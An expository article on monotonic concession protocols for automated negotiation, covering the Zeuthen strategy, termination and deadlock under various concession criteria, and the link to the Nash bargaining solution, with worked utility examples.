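# Monotonic concession in negotiation: the protocol, its strategic properties and tit-for-tat concession

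## What is a monotonic concession protocol?

A monotonic concession protocol is a set of bargaining rules under which a party may repeat its last offer or improve it for the other side, but may not take back what it has offered. Most people have bargained this way without any rules. For example, a seller asks 120 euros for a bicycle and a buyer offers 60. The seller comes down to 110 and the buyer goes up to 70. The seller stays at 110, the buyer offers 80, the seller asks 95, the buyer offers 90, and the seller accepts. These offers are monotonic because each side's price either stayed the same or moved toward the other's. If the buyer had offered 80 and then 70, the seller might have thought it rude, but a monotonic concession protocol would forbid it.

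Economists worked on the underlying idea from 1930 onwards, and computer scientists later turned it into exact rules that programs could use to negotiate with one another. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, imagine representatives of several companies meeting to agree on public rules for how their programs will bargain, for instance over sharing telephone traffic between networks. Each company then writes its own program. Such rules must define exactly what counts as a concession and when the talks end, which takes a few ideas from bargaining theory.

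### Four deals and their worth

Ann mills flour, Bob runs a bakery, and they are negotiating a contract for the coming year. Four contracts are possible. Each is a complete package of price, quantity and delivery dates that the other party could accept as it stands, and "offer" and "deal" will always mean such a package. A party's utility for a deal is a number that measures how much the party values it. The table gives Ann's utility, Bob's utility and the product of the two for each deal.

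| Deal | Ann | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 25 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 75 | 50 | 3,750 |
| 3 | 50 | 75 | 3,750 |
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 2,500 |
| Conflict deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The conflict deal in the last row is the outcome if the negotiation fails. Ann keeps her flour, Bob has no supplier, and both get 0. Each person's utilities are on their own scale, so Ann's 75 and Bob's 75 need not stand for the same amount of satisfaction. Within one person's scale, a gamble is worth the probability-weighted average of its outcomes, so a fair coin toss between deals 2 and 3 is worth 62.5 to Ann, halfway between 75 and 50.

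A party's reservation value is the lowest utility it will accept rather than walk away. If Ann has no other customer, hers is 0 and she would take any of the four deals over none. If a second baker has already promised her a contract worth 40 to her, her reservation value rises to 40, and she would no longer accept deal 4.

All four deals are Pareto-optimal, because switching from one to another helps one party only by hurting the other. Suppose the lawyers draft a fifth contract worth 60 to Ann and 50 to Bob. It is the same as deal 2 except for a clause that is bad for Ann and makes no difference to Bob. This contract is not Pareto-optimal because deal 2 dominates it, meaning that deal 2 is better for Ann and no worse for Bob.

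Pareto-optimality rules out wasteful deals but does not determine which of the four to choose. One well-known way to choose is the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximizes the Nash product, which is the product of the two parties' gains over the conflict deal. John Nash showed in 1950 that parties who satisfy certain conditions of rationality and symmetry will settle on this deal. Changing the units of Bob's utility does not affect the choice, since doubling all his numbers doubles every product and keeps their order the same. In the example, deals 2 and 3 tie at 3,750. Nash's theory has no such ties because it assumes a continuous set of deals, in which every point on the line between any two deals is available. If Ann and Bob could agree on a coin toss between deals 2 and 3, each would expect 62.5, and the product would be about 3,906, higher than at any other point on the line.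 Negotiators who must choose from a short list of contracts cannot do this, and the tie will cause problems.

### The rules for two parties

The textbook rules, which Endriss (2006), in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, sets out for a finite list of deals, run as follows.

1. The negotiation proceeds in rounds. In each round both parties announce an offer at the same moment. In the first round each may propose any deal.
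2. In every later round a party either concedes, which means proposing a deal that the other party values more than the previous offer, or stands still and repeats that offer.
3. The parties have an agreement as soon as one side's offer is at least as good for the other side as the other side's own demand.
4. If both offers pass this test, a coin toss decides between them.
5. If both parties stand still in the same round, the negotiation ends and the outcome is the conflict deal.

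Let *a* be Ann's current offer and *b* Bob's, and let *u*<sub>A</sub> and *u*<sub>B</sub> be their utility functions. They agree when *u*<sub>B</sub>(*a*) ≥ *u*<sub>B</sub>(*b*), or *u*<sub>A</sub>(*b*) ≥ *u*<sub>A</sub>(*a*), or both.

In round 1, Ann and Bob each propose the deal they like best, which is deal 1 for Ann and deal 4 for Bob. Each proposal is worth 100 to the person making it and 25 to the other, so there is no agreement. In round 2, Ann concedes by proposing deal 2, which raises her offer to Bob from 25 to 50, while Bob repeats deal 4. The protocol allows this because the talks break down only if neither of them concedes in a round. In round 3, Ann repeats deal 2 and Bob moves to deal 3. Each is now asking for 75 and being offered 50.

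Round 4 can go four ways. If Ann concedes and Bob does not, they agree on deal 3, which gives Ann 50 and Bob 75. If Bob concedes and Ann does not, they agree on deal 2, which gives Ann 75 and Bob 50. If both concede, Ann proposes deal 3 and Bob proposes deal 2, so each offers the other more than the other is asking for. A coin toss then decides between the two deals, and each has an expected payoff of 62.5. If neither concedes, both get nothing, even though a concession by either would have produced a deal they both preferred to failure.

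When every offer is Pareto-optimal, as in these rounds, the two halves of the agreement test are either both met or both unmet. If Bob likes Ann's offer at least as much as his own, then Ann must like Bob's offer at least as much as hers, because otherwise her offer would dominate his. One offer can pass alone only if someone has proposed a deal that is not Pareto-optimal. Suppose that in round 4 Bob proposes the fifth contract, worth 60 to Ann and 50 to himself, while Ann stays at deal 2. Her offer gives him the 50 he is asking for, but his gives her 60, less than the 75 she is asking for. Only her offer passes, so deal 2 is the outcome without a toss.

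### Strict and weak forms

Rule 2 as stated is the strict form of the protocol, in which a new offer must either repeat the old one or be better for the other side, *u*<sub>B</sub>(*a′*) > *u*<sub>B</sub>(*a*). In the weak form, the new offer need only be no worse for the other side, *u*<sub>B</sub>(*a′*) ≥ *u*<sub>B</sub>(*a*). The two forms differ when a party wants to switch between deals that the other side values equally. If Ann has offered the fifth contract and then notices the useless clause, the weak form lets her replace it with deal 2, which gains her 15 and costs Bob nothing. The strict form does not, because deal 2 neither repeats her offer nor improves it for Bob. Among Pareto-optimal deals the difference hardly matters, because two such deals that are equal for Bob are also equal for Ann.

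The first published version of the protocol, in Zlotkin and Rosenschein's *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains* (1989), had a weak rule that restricted the proposer's own utility rather than the other party's. A party could never demand more utility for itself than it had demanded before. On its own, this rule would count Ann's move from deal 2 to the fifth contract as a concession, because her utility falls from 75 to 60, though Bob gains nothing. The 1989 protocol avoids the problem by allowing only Pareto-optimal offers that leave neither party worse off than the conflict deal. Among such offers, any move that lowers Ann's utility raises Bob's. Endriss calls a move that is merely worse for the proposer an "egocentric" concession, and notes that with two parties it is equivalent to an ordinary concession as long as nobody proposes a dominated deal.

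The 1989 version also settles crossed offers differently. If both offers pass the agreement test, the one with the higher Nash product wins, and the parties toss a coin only if the products are equal. Ann's deal 3 and Bob's deal 2 both have a product of 3,750, so a coin toss still decides between them. If Bob had instead moved from deal 3 to deal 1 in the same round, the plain coin toss would have given him an even chance of ending up with 25. Under the 1989 rule, deal 3 wins by 3,750 to 2,500, so Bob loses nothing by conceding too much.

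### Protocol and strategy

Under these rules, Ann decides when to concede and how far. Her strategy is her private plan for choosing among the moves the protocol allows. Zlotkin and Rosenschein compare the protocol to the rules for moving the pieces in chess, and the strategy to a player's way of choosing the next move. If Ann concedes too often or too far, she ends up with a worse contract than she could have had, and if she concedes too seldom, she risks the conflict deal.

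How well a strategy does depends on the strategy it meets, so strategies are usually analysed using the Nash equilibrium. This is a set of strategies, one for each party, from which no party gains by changing only its own. Suppose that in round 4, taken by itself, Ann is on deal 2 and plans to concede, while Bob is on deal 3 and plans to stand still. If only Ann changed her plan, she would get 0 instead of 50. If only Bob changed his, he would expect 62.5 from the coin instead of a certain 75. This pair of plans is therefore an equilibrium, and so is the pair in which Bob concedes and Ann stands still. A pair in which both stand still is not, since either party could get 50 instead of 0 by conceding. Ann and Bob prefer different equilibria, and the rules don't determine which one they reach. Computer scientists who design protocols call a strategy stable if it forms an equilibrium when everybody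 uses it, and an outcome efficient if it is at least Pareto-optimal.

### Negotiating without the rule

Much negotiation, between people and between programs, follows looser rules. In the alternating-offers protocol the parties take turns, and the one whose turn it is either accepts the last offer or makes a new one. Neither party has to concede. The bicycle buyer and seller bargained this way, and they moved steadily towards 90 out of habit, though either could have retreated. Offers cannot cross, because each party hears the other's latest offer before answering it, so no coin toss is needed. Refusing to concede is also much less risky. Two stubborn parties can repeat themselves until a deadline passes or one of them leaves, whereas in the monotonic concession protocol a single round in which both repeat themselves ends the negotiation without a deal. Writers on negotiation sometimes describe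 a program as making "monotonic concessions" when it bargains under alternating offers. The phrase then describes the program's strategy, which its designer could change without breaking any rule.

A common strategy of that sort is time-dependent concession, in which a party lowers its demand along a fixed curve as the deadline approaches, whatever the other side does. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, gave programs a range of tactics for generating offers and counter-offers, and the usual curve comes from that line of work:

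*u*(*t*) = *u*<sub>max</sub> − (*u*<sub>max</sub> − *r*) · *t*<sup>1/*e*</sup>

Here *t* is the fraction of the available time that has passed, *u*(*t*) is the utility the party demands for itself, *u*<sub>max</sub> is its opening demand and *r* is its reservation value. The parameter *e* controls when the party concedes. Suppose Ann opens at 100 with a reservation value of 40. Halfway to the deadline she demands about 98 if *e* is 0.2, 70 if *e* is 1, and about 48 if *e* is 5. A party with *e* below 1 holds firm until late (the "Boulware" style), and a party with *e* above 1 gives way early (the "conceder" style).

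### Where the idea came from

The protocol descends from a model that the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen published in his 1930 book *Problems of Monopoly and Economic Warfare*. In this model, two parties repeatedly decide whether to concede, and the talks collapse if neither does. Zeuthen proposed that the party less willing to risk a collapse should make the next concession, a rule now known as the Zeuthen strategy. He wrote before economists had the modern theory of utility. Harsanyi (1956), in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*, restated his reasoning in modern terms and found that it leads to the same settlement as Nash's very different theory, the deal with the largest product of the parties' gains. Bishop (1964), in *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining*, adds that Harsanyi also compared Zeuthen's theory with that of the British economist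 John Hicks and judged Hicks's distinctly inferior.

More than thirty years after Harsanyi's article, the computer scientists Gilad Zlotkin and Jeffrey Rosenschein made the idea into a protocol. In their 1989 paper, two postmen meet at the post office, each with a bag of letters, and may swap letters before setting out. A postman's utility for a deal is the walking distance it saves him compared with delivering all of his own letters. Under the conflict deal, each delivers his own letters and saves nothing. Zlotkin and Rosenschein already use the name "Zeuthen strategy" in this paper, but they call the rules themselves only a "negotiation protocol". According to Endriss's university lectures, *Bilateral Negotiation* (2006), the name "monotonic concession protocol" dates from Rosenschein and Zlotkin's 1994 book *Rules of Encounter*.

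## Does the protocol always end, and can the parties check that the rule is kept?

If the list of possible deals is finite, two parties who follow the strict rules cannot negotiate forever. Each time Ann concedes, she proposes a deal that Bob values more than her previous one, so she can never return to an earlier deal. The same holds for Bob, so with *m* possible deals each party can concede at most *m* − 1 times. The talks end if neither concedes in a round, so every round between the first and the last includes at least one concession, and there are at most 2(*m* − 1) such rounds. Adding the opening round and a possible final standstill gives at most 2*m* rounds.

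With four deals, the limit for Ann and Bob is eight rounds, but their negotiation always ends by the fourth. They open at deals 1 and 4, three steps apart. Every round without a breakdown brings them at least one step closer, and they agree once the gap is gone.

The proof shows that the negotiation ends, but the limit on rounds can be very large when there are many possible deals. Payne (2013), in *Bargaining / Negotiation*, points out that the number of deals grows exponentially with the number of tasks the parties are dividing. Two postmen can divide 20 letters in 2<sup>20</sup> ways, a little over a million, which puts the limit at about two million rounds.

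The proof also depends on the list being finite. Suppose the bicycle seller could name any price, including any fraction of a cent, and the buyer refused to move from 80 euros. The seller could come down from 110 euros by 10, then 5, then 2.50, halving the step each time. Every move would be a concession, but the price would never reach 90, so the negotiation could go on forever. Prices in whole cents prevent this. The proof does not cover a party that never answers. Endriss suggests a time limit for that case, after which silence counts as a refusal to concede.

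### Sideways moves

The counting argument fails for the weak form of the protocol, in which a new offer need only be no worse for the other side. Suppose Ann is offering deal 2 and Bob deal 3. Ann switches to the fifth contract, the one with the useless clause, then back to deal 2 in the next round, and so on. Bob values the two contracts equally, so each switch is legal. They never agree, because she always offers him 50 and he wants 75, while he offers her 50 and she wants at least 60. The talks never break down either, because Ann never makes the same offer two rounds in a row.

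A different stopping rule solves the problem. Payne's version allows any offer that the other side likes no less than the last one, but ends the negotiation when neither party concedes. If only an offer that is better for the other side counts as a concession, Ann's first sideways move ends the talks unless Bob concedes in the same round. Zlotkin and Rosenschein used a similar rule in 1989, declaring a conflict whenever neither party had lowered its demand for itself since the previous round. Under either rule, the weak form ends for the same reason as the strict one, because every round but the last must change a number that can move in only one direction and can take only finitely many values.

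### Two parties can always concede

In a two-party negotiation, a party that wants to concede always has a deal it can propose. If Ann and Bob have not yet agreed, Bob prefers his own offer to Ann's (*u*<sub>B</sub>(*b*) > *u*<sub>B</sub>(*a*)). Ann can therefore propose *b* herself, which the rules allow because *b* is on the list of deals and is better for Bob than her last offer. By the same reasoning, Bob can propose *a*. So if a two-party negotiation breaks down, both parties could have conceded and chose not to.

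Endriss calls a definition of "concession" deadlock-free if, at every stage before an agreement, at least one party can make a concession. Standing still is always allowed, so a deadlock occurs when that is all any party can do. The parties then end up with the conflict deal whether they want it or not.

### Who needs to know what

When Ann copies Bob's offer, she can be sure that she is conceding even if she knows nothing else about his preferences. He must prefer his own offer to her last one, or the talks would already be over. But copying his offer means giving in completely. To be sure that any smaller step is a concession, she needs to know his utility function.

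Bob has a much easier job, because he can check whether Ann has conceded by comparing her new offer with her old one using only his own utilities. Endriss points out this asymmetry in the lectures, and notes that game theorists usually assume that parties know each other's utility functions, which is not always a suitable assumption for negotiating programs. The postmen's protocol requires even more knowledge, because each postman may offer only Pareto-optimal deals and so must know which letters the other is carrying.

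This matters little when the parties bargain only over price, because every buyer prefers a lower one, but it matters when an offer combines several issues. Suppose Ann and Bob are settling the price of a tonne of flour and how often she delivers.

| Package | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 300 euros, weekly delivery | 100 | 40 |
| 300 euros, daily delivery | 80 | 20 |
| 280 euros, weekly delivery | 60 | 100 |
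| 280 euros, daily delivery | 40 | 80 |

Ann opens with the first package. She assumes that a baker wants fresh flour, so in the next round she offers daily delivery at the same price. The extra trips cost her 20. Bob has a large storeroom and would have to pay somebody to unload every morning, so the change costs him 20 too. Ann knows she has made a sacrifice, but Bob can see that she has broken the rule. Lowering the price instead would have cost her 40 and brought him 60.

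Her mistake was to propose a deal dominated by her current proposal, and she cannot tell which deals are dominated without knowing Bob's utilities. Zheng, Chakraborty and colleagues describe a worse version of this problem in *Multiagent Negotiation on Multiple Issues with Incomplete Information*. In a negotiation over price alone, if any price suits both sides, the seller's reservation price does, so a seller who has conceded that far has done all she can. In a negotiation over packages, she can concede to her reservation value and still propose a package that the other side would refuse, even though it would have accepted others worth just as much to her.

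An outside referee has the same problem as Ann. As Endriss notes, the referee can see whether the offers arrive at the same moment, but can recognise a concession only by knowing the utility functions, which the parties may keep private or misreport. If Bob falsely complains that Ann's last offer was no better for him than the one before, the referee cannot check his claim.

### Seven meanings of "concession"

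If Cleo, who owns the lorry that would carry the flour, joins the talks, all three parties must sign the same contract. Endriss keeps the structure of the two-party protocol, and the talks still fail if nobody concedes in a round. The parties agree when one of them makes an offer that each of the others finds at least as good as their own.

With three parties, what Ann must do to concede is much less clear, since an offer that is better for Bob may be worse for Cleo. Endriss compares seven possible criteria. The first six match the ordinary definition when there are only two parties, and the seventh is the egocentric concession. The verdicts in the table are his, except the one on deadlock under the Pareto criterion.

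| Criterion | Compared with the proposer's last offer, the new one must | Always ends? | Free of deadlock? | Can the others check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | be better for every other party | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weak | be better for at least one other party | No | Yes | Only if they report their gains to one another |
| Pareto | be worse for no other party and better for at least one | Yes | No | Only if they report their gains to one another |
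| Utilitarian | raise the sum of the others' utilities | Yes | Yes | No |
| Egalitarian | raise the lowest utility among the others | Yes | No | No |
| Nash | raise the product of the others' utilities | Yes | Only if every deal except the conflict deal gives everybody more than 0 | No |
| Egocentric | be worse for the proposer | Yes | Yes | No |

No row has a plain yes in all three columns. Strong concessions are easy to check but can end in deadlock. The utilitarian and egocentric criteria always end and never deadlock, but under both, Ann could cheat without Bob or Cleo being able to prove it.

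### The endless cycle under the weak criterion

For six of the criteria, the argument for two parties also proves termination. Each concession moves the proposer's offer strictly upward on some scale, such as the sum of the others' utilities, and the list of deals is finite, so the concessions must end. The weak criterion has no such scale. Suppose Ann can choose between a contract worth 30 to Bob and 10 to Cleo and another worth 10 to Bob and 30 to Cleo, while Bob and Cleo each hold out for 40. She offers the first contract, then the second, which is better for Cleo, then the first again, which is better for Bob. Each switch is a weak concession, so she can alternate between the two contracts indefinitely.

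Two weak concessions in a row can return a party to its original proposal. Under each of the other criteria, two concessions in a row always make one larger concession of the same kind.

### Deadlock under the Pareto criterion

The Pareto criterion seems the natural choice, since it lets Ann make an offer that is better for Bob as long as it is no worse for Cleo. Endriss's original paper gave a three-party example in which nobody could make a Pareto concession. Endriss's *Errata* withdraws the example because the third party could in fact move to the first party's offer. With the original paper's utilities, that move is better for both other parties, so the example does not show a deadlock under the strong criterion either. *Errata* leaves open whether negotiation can deadlock under the Pareto criterion.

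The negotiation can deadlock under either criterion, as in this example. Only three contracts are possible, P, Q and R. Ann is proposing P, Bob is proposing Q and Cleo is proposing R.

| Contract | Proposed by | Ann | Bob | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Ann | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Q | Bob | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| R | Cleo | 10 | 30 | 20 |

They have no agreement, because each is asking for 20, but P gives Bob only 10, Q gives Cleo only 10, and R gives Ann only 10. Ann is proposing Cleo's favourite contract, so any change she makes hurts Cleo. Bob is proposing Ann's favourite and Cleo is proposing Bob's, so any change Bob makes hurts Ann and any change Cleo makes hurts Bob. Nobody can make a Pareto concession, and so nobody can make a strong one, since every strong concession is also a Pareto concession. All three will get 0, although each would prefer any of the contracts.

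Each party here is proposing its second-best contract, which may seem odd. This matters because three parties who open with three different favourites cannot be deadlocked in the first round. In a deadlock, Cleo would have to prefer Ann's favourite to Bob's, since otherwise Ann could concede by adopting Bob's favourite, which would please Bob without making Cleo worse off. Cleo would also have to prefer Bob's favourite to Ann's, since otherwise Bob could concede to Ann in the same way. Cleo cannot hold both preferences. With a fourth party, Dan, a first-round deadlock is possible even when everybody opens with their favourite contract, as the next table shows.

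| Proposed by | Ann | Bob | Cleo | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Bob | 30 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Cleo | 20 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Dan | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

Ann and Bob have similar tastes, and so do Cleo and Dan. If Ann adopts Bob's contract, Cleo drops from 20 to 10. If she adopts Cleo's or Dan's, Bob loses. Any such switch by one of the other three would also hurt either their ally or someone in the other pair, so the negotiation is deadlocked from the start, even though the opening offers are ordinary.

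The egalitarian criterion can deadlock in an even simpler case, where a single prize is worth 30 to whoever wins it and each loser gets 10. Whatever Ann proposes, at least one of the others loses, so the lowest utility among them is always 10 and she cannot raise it. If losers get 0 instead, the product of the others' utilities is always 0, so the Nash criterion deadlocks too.

Endriss proves that the utilitarian criterion never deadlocks. If there is no agreement, somebody prefers their own offer to the current offer with the largest total utility. Switching to that offer would lower this person's utility but not the total, so the others' combined utility would rise, as the criterion requires. In the three-party deadlock, Bob can move from Q to P. Ann's utility falls from 30 to 20 and Cleo's rises from 10 to 30, so their combined utility rises by 10, and all three then settle on P. The same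 proof works for the Nash criterion with products in place of sums, as long as all utilities are above 0.

Unlike the product, the sum depends on the scale used for each person's utilities. Tripling all of Ann's utilities doesn't change what she wants, but Bob's move would then lower her utility by 30 and raise Cleo's by 20, so it would no longer count as a concession. Somebody could still make a utilitarian concession, but which moves are legal would depend on the units.

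### Backing out of a deadlock

Endriss considers deadlock a worse fault than endless talks. The designer of a protocol can prevent endless talks by tightening the definition of a concession, but can prevent deadlock only by loosening it. Wooldridge, Bussmann and Klosterberg ran into the problem of deadlock in a 1996 paper that treated production sequencing as a negotiation. They required every concession to satisfy both the Pareto and the utilitarian criterion, and saw that their agents could get stuck. They therefore allowed backtracking, which lets a party propose a deal that is neither a concession nor a repetition of its last offer. Backtracking would make Bob's move from Q to P legal, even though it hurts Ann.

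Endriss objects that a protocol with backtracking is arguably no longer a monotonic concession protocol. Unlimited backtracking also lets a party cycle through the same proposals, so the proof of termination no longer holds unless another rule limits how often a party may backtrack.

### Checking a concession among several parties

Bob can check Ann's concessions alone when there are two parties, but with three he can judge only how her offers affect him. Endriss therefore asks whether the other parties can detect a violation together, even if none of them knows anyone else's utilities. Under the strong criterion they can, because Ann's new offer must be better for everybody else, and anyone for whom it is not will notice. Under the Pareto criterion, anyone who loses can object at once, but if the offer changes nothing for anybody, the others discover the violation only by telling each other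 that they haven't gained. Checking the weak criterion also depends on such reports, and people can lie in them. Bob might hide a gain to make it look as if Ann still owed a concession.

The sum, minimum and product of utilities each depend on several parties' utilities, so no party can check them alone. An egocentric concession depends only on the proposer's utility, which no one else knows.

### Who should concede when there are several parties?

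Under Zeuthen's rule, the party less willing to risk a breakdown concedes next. The rule measures a party's willingness by the share of its current demand that it would lose by accepting the other's offer. Endriss tried three ways of extending the rule to larger groups, and two of them had problems.

In the first, which Wooldridge and colleagues had also proposed, each party works out its loss under the worst of the current offers. Suppose Ann's offer is worth 10 to her and 9 to each of the others. Bob's is worth 8 to Ann, 10 to himself and 5 to Cleo, and Cleo's is worth 8 to Ann, 5 to Bob and 10 to herself. In the worst case Ann would lose 2 out of 10, or 0.2, while Bob and Cleo would each lose 5 out of 10, or 0.5. Ann's figure is the lowest, so she has to concede. If these are the only three deals, she can only adopt Bob's offer or Cleo's. If she takes Bob's, her figure drops to 0 and the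 others stay at 0.5, because Bob's worst case is still Cleo's offer and Cleo's is still his. Ann has to concede again in the next round, but no concession she can make would change the figures. Yet Bob and Cleo could have accepted her original offer and lost only 1 each. Endriss suggests choosing the party with the lowest figure among those that can still make an effective concession.

The second extension builds on the link Harsanyi found between Zeuthen's rule and the Nash product. Whoever has proposed the deal with the smallest product must concede. Suppose Ann's offer gives Ann, Bob and Cleo 5, 3 and 3 respectively, a product of 45, while Bob's gives them 4, 2 and 10 and Cleo's gives them 4, 10 and 2, both with a product of 80. Ann's offer passes the agreement test because it gives Bob and Cleo 3 each, and each would get only 2 from their own offer. The talks therefore end on the deal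 with the smallest product before the rule has any effect. Endriss admits that the example is somewhat unrealistic, since Bob and Cleo are not proposing their favourite deals, and leaves open whether real negotiations would reach such a position.

His third version replaces the product with the sum of the products of all pairs. He thought it promising but did not analyse it further. The example just given is a problem for this version too, because the talks still end on Ann's offer, which scores 39 when each pair is counted once, while the others score 68.

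### Later protocols

A less ambitious approach is to restrict who negotiates with whom. *One-to-Many Monotonic Concession Negotiation Protocol* (Badica and Scafes, 2009) adapts the rules to one party negotiating with many, redefines agreement and concession for that case, and discusses strategies modelled on Zeuthen's.

Zheng and colleagues propose a way for parties to concede without knowing each other's utilities. The parties take turns. On its turn, a party lowers the utility it demands for itself, then looks at all the packages worth exactly that much to it and proposes the one closest to the average of everyone's latest offers. These are egocentric concessions in Endriss's terms, since no rule ensures that a new offer is better for anyone else. Zheng and colleagues prove that the parties will still reach an agreement if everyone eventually concedes down to the reservation value, the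 utility functions are suitably curved, and the set of packages acceptable to all of them is not vanishingly thin.

They also simulated 100 random negotiations for each of several group sizes. On average two parties needed about 72 rounds and nine parties about 97, and the deals had between 88 and 93 percent of the largest possible Nash product. In these runs every party kept conceding. In a separate simulation with five parties, one party stopped conceding partway through. The others conceded only as much as they saw the rest conceding, so they soon stopped too, and the talks stalled although all five would have accepted some of the possible packages.

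Most recent work on negotiation among several parties uses protocols that do not require concessions. According to *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025), which extends MiCRO, a strategy of small concessions, to more than two parties, the most widely used protocol is a stacked version of alternating offers, in which any party may accept the latest proposal or make a new one.

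## Who should concede next, and by how much?

In each round, a party following the protocol must decide whether to concede and by how much. The Zeuthen strategy is a rule for both decisions. Ann opens with the deal she likes best. In each later round, she works out how much she would lose by accepting Bob's current offer, as a share of what she would lose if the talks collapsed. She calculates the same figure for Bob and concedes if hers is no higher than his. She concedes just enough to make his figure lower than hers, so that he should concede next.

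Endriss calls this figure a party's willingness to risk conflict. For Ann's offer *a* and Bob's offer *b*, Ann's figure is

*Z*<sub>A</sub> = (*u*<sub>A</sub>(*a*) − *u*<sub>A</sub>(*b*)) / (*u*<sub>A</sub>(*a*) − *u*<sub>A</sub>(conflict))

The numerator is her loss if she accepts Bob's offer rather than getting her own, and the denominator is her loss if there is no deal. When the conflict deal is worth 0, the denominator is *u*<sub>A</sub>(*a*). A value near 1 means that Bob's offer is hardly better for her than no deal, so she has little to lose by holding out. A value near 0 means that his offer is almost as good for her as her own, so she would lose far more from no deal than from accepting it.

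Zeuthen's own process divided a single sum. As *Equity dynamics in bargaining without information exchange* (2015) describes it, both parties begin by demanding the whole pie, and the one less willing to accept a breakdown trims its demand slightly, until the two demands fit together. Suppose Ann demands 80 of 100 euros, Bob demands 70, and both value money in proportion to the amount. Accepting the other's offer would cost either of them 50 euros. That is 0.625 of Ann's demand and about 0.71 of Bob's, so Ann, who is asking for more, concedes next. If they continue in small steps, they end up near an even split.

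### Three contracts

Ann and Bob's four deals were symmetric, so their two figures would always be equal. Suppose that a year later they have to choose among three contracts, and failure is again worth 0 to both.

| Contract | Ann | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| G | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| H | 4 | 8 | 32 |

In round 1 Ann proposes F and Bob proposes H. Ann would lose 6 of her 10 by accepting H, or 0.6, and Bob would lose 6 of his 8 by accepting F, or 0.75. Ann would lose the smaller proportion, so she concedes in round 2 by offering G, while Bob repeats H. Ann would now lose 4 of 8 by accepting Bob's offer, or 0.5, and Bob would lose 3 of 8 by accepting hers, or 0.375, so Bob concedes in round 3. His only possible concession short of F is G, and they agree on it. Ann gets 8 of a possible 10 and Bob gets 5 of a possible 8, so Ann does better relative to her maximum even though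 she conceded first.

G is the smallest concession Ann can make that requires Bob to concede next. A fourth contract worth 9 to Ann and 3 to Bob would have been a smaller concession, but Ann's figure would then have been 0.56 against Bob's 0.625, so she would have had to concede again in the next round.

*A Multi-Agent Consensus Protocol for Stable Software Remodularization* (2026) describes a protocol that uses this rule about size to regroup the modules of a large program. An agent makes a larger concession only when no smaller one is available. On a system of 113 modules, each step takes 1.24 seconds on average.

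### Why comparing risks means comparing products

G also has the largest Nash product, and this is no accident. Take the condition under which Ann concedes, with conflict worth 0 to both:

(*u*<sub>A</sub>(*a*) − *u*<sub>A</sub>(*b*)) / *u*<sub>A</sub>(*a*) ≤ (*u*<sub>B</sub>(*b*) − *u*<sub>B</sub>(*a*)) / *u*<sub>B</sub>(*b*)

Multiply both sides by *u*<sub>A</sub>(*a*) · *u*<sub>B</sub>(*b*). The term *u*<sub>A</sub>(*a*) · *u*<sub>B</sub>(*b*) then appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

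*u*<sub>A</sub>(*a*) · *u*<sub>B</sub>(*a*) ≤ *u*<sub>A</sub>(*b*) · *u*<sub>B</sub>(*b*)

So Ann concedes exactly when the product of her offer is no larger than the product of Bob's. In the example, F's product of 20 was below H's 32, and then H's 32 was below G's 40.

Two Zeuthen players therefore reach the Nash bargaining solution, a theorem that Endriss credits to Harsanyi. Suppose every offer is Pareto-optimal and a single deal, *x*, has the largest product of utilities. Ann opens with a deal at least as good for her as *x*. Whenever she has to concede, moving to *x* would be enough, because no other deal has a larger product. Since she always makes the smallest sufficient concession, she never goes past *x*, and neither does Bob, by the same reasoning. The talks cannot break down, because the party whose offer has the smaller product concedes in every round. When they agree, the deal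 gives each of them at least as much as *x* would, and since *x* is Pareto-optimal, the deal must be *x*.

If two deals tie for the largest product, as deals 2 and 3 did in the original negotiation, both parties should concede at the last step, and each then has a reason to depart from the strategy.

The proof depends on Ann opening with her favourite contract. Suppose she instead opens with a further contract worth 6 to each of them. Its product is 36 and that of Bob's offer, H, is 32, so Bob must concede, and he can do so by accepting. They settle on a product of 36 although G would have given 40, and Ann cannot go back to G because the protocol forbids her to retreat. Dias and Vetschera, in *Multiple local optima in Zeuthen-Hicks bargaining*, trace this worry to a 1971 article by Edward Saraydar. They also show that the product can have two separate peaks in a negotiation over price, for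 instance when a party cares especially about reaching some target price. A buyer and seller who know only how the product changes near their current offers may then stop at the lower peak. If both utility functions are concave, meaning that each further euro is worth no more than the last, there is only one peak.

### Harsanyi's derivation

Zeuthen argued for the rule on intuitive grounds. Harsanyi asked whether rational bargainers would have to follow it, and derived it from four postulates, which Endriss lists as follows.

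1. Symmetry: the two parties follow identical strategies.
2. Perfect information: each can correctly estimate the probability that the other will definitely reject a given proposal.
3. Monotonicity: the more a party would lose by taking the other's offer in place of its own, the more likely it is to refuse, or at least it is no less likely.
4. Expected-utility maximisation: a party concedes if and only if that gives it a higher expected utility than refusing.

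Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the probability that Ann rejects Bob's offer, and *p*<sub>B</sub> the probability that Bob rejects hers. If Ann rejects his offer, she gets *u*<sub>A</sub>(*a*) if he gives in and 0 if he does not, so she expects (1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>) · *u*<sub>A</sub>(*a*). If she accepts, she gets *u*<sub>A</sub>(*b*) for certain. Accepting is better when *p*<sub>B</sub> is greater than *Z*<sub>A</sub>, so her willingness to risk conflict is the highest chance of a refusal that she can tolerate. In round 1 of the example, Ann expects 10 · (1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>) if she insists on F and gets 4 if she accepts, so insisting is better as long as Bob's chance of refusing is below 0.6. Bob can tolerate a chance of up to 0.75 that Ann refuses.

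Each party's choice now depends on the other's, and a single round in which each side can only accept or hold out has three equilibria. Ann gives in for certain and Bob refuses for certain, or the reverse, or each refuses with a probability equal to the other's risk figure. Expected utility alone cannot select one of them, so the postulates of symmetry and monotonicity are needed. Symmetry requires the same function of the two risk figures to determine both parties' behaviour. Monotonicity rules out a function under which the party with the higher risk figure gives in, because that party would become less likely to refuse as its loss from giving in grew. This leaves Zeuthen's rule that the party with the lower figure concedes.

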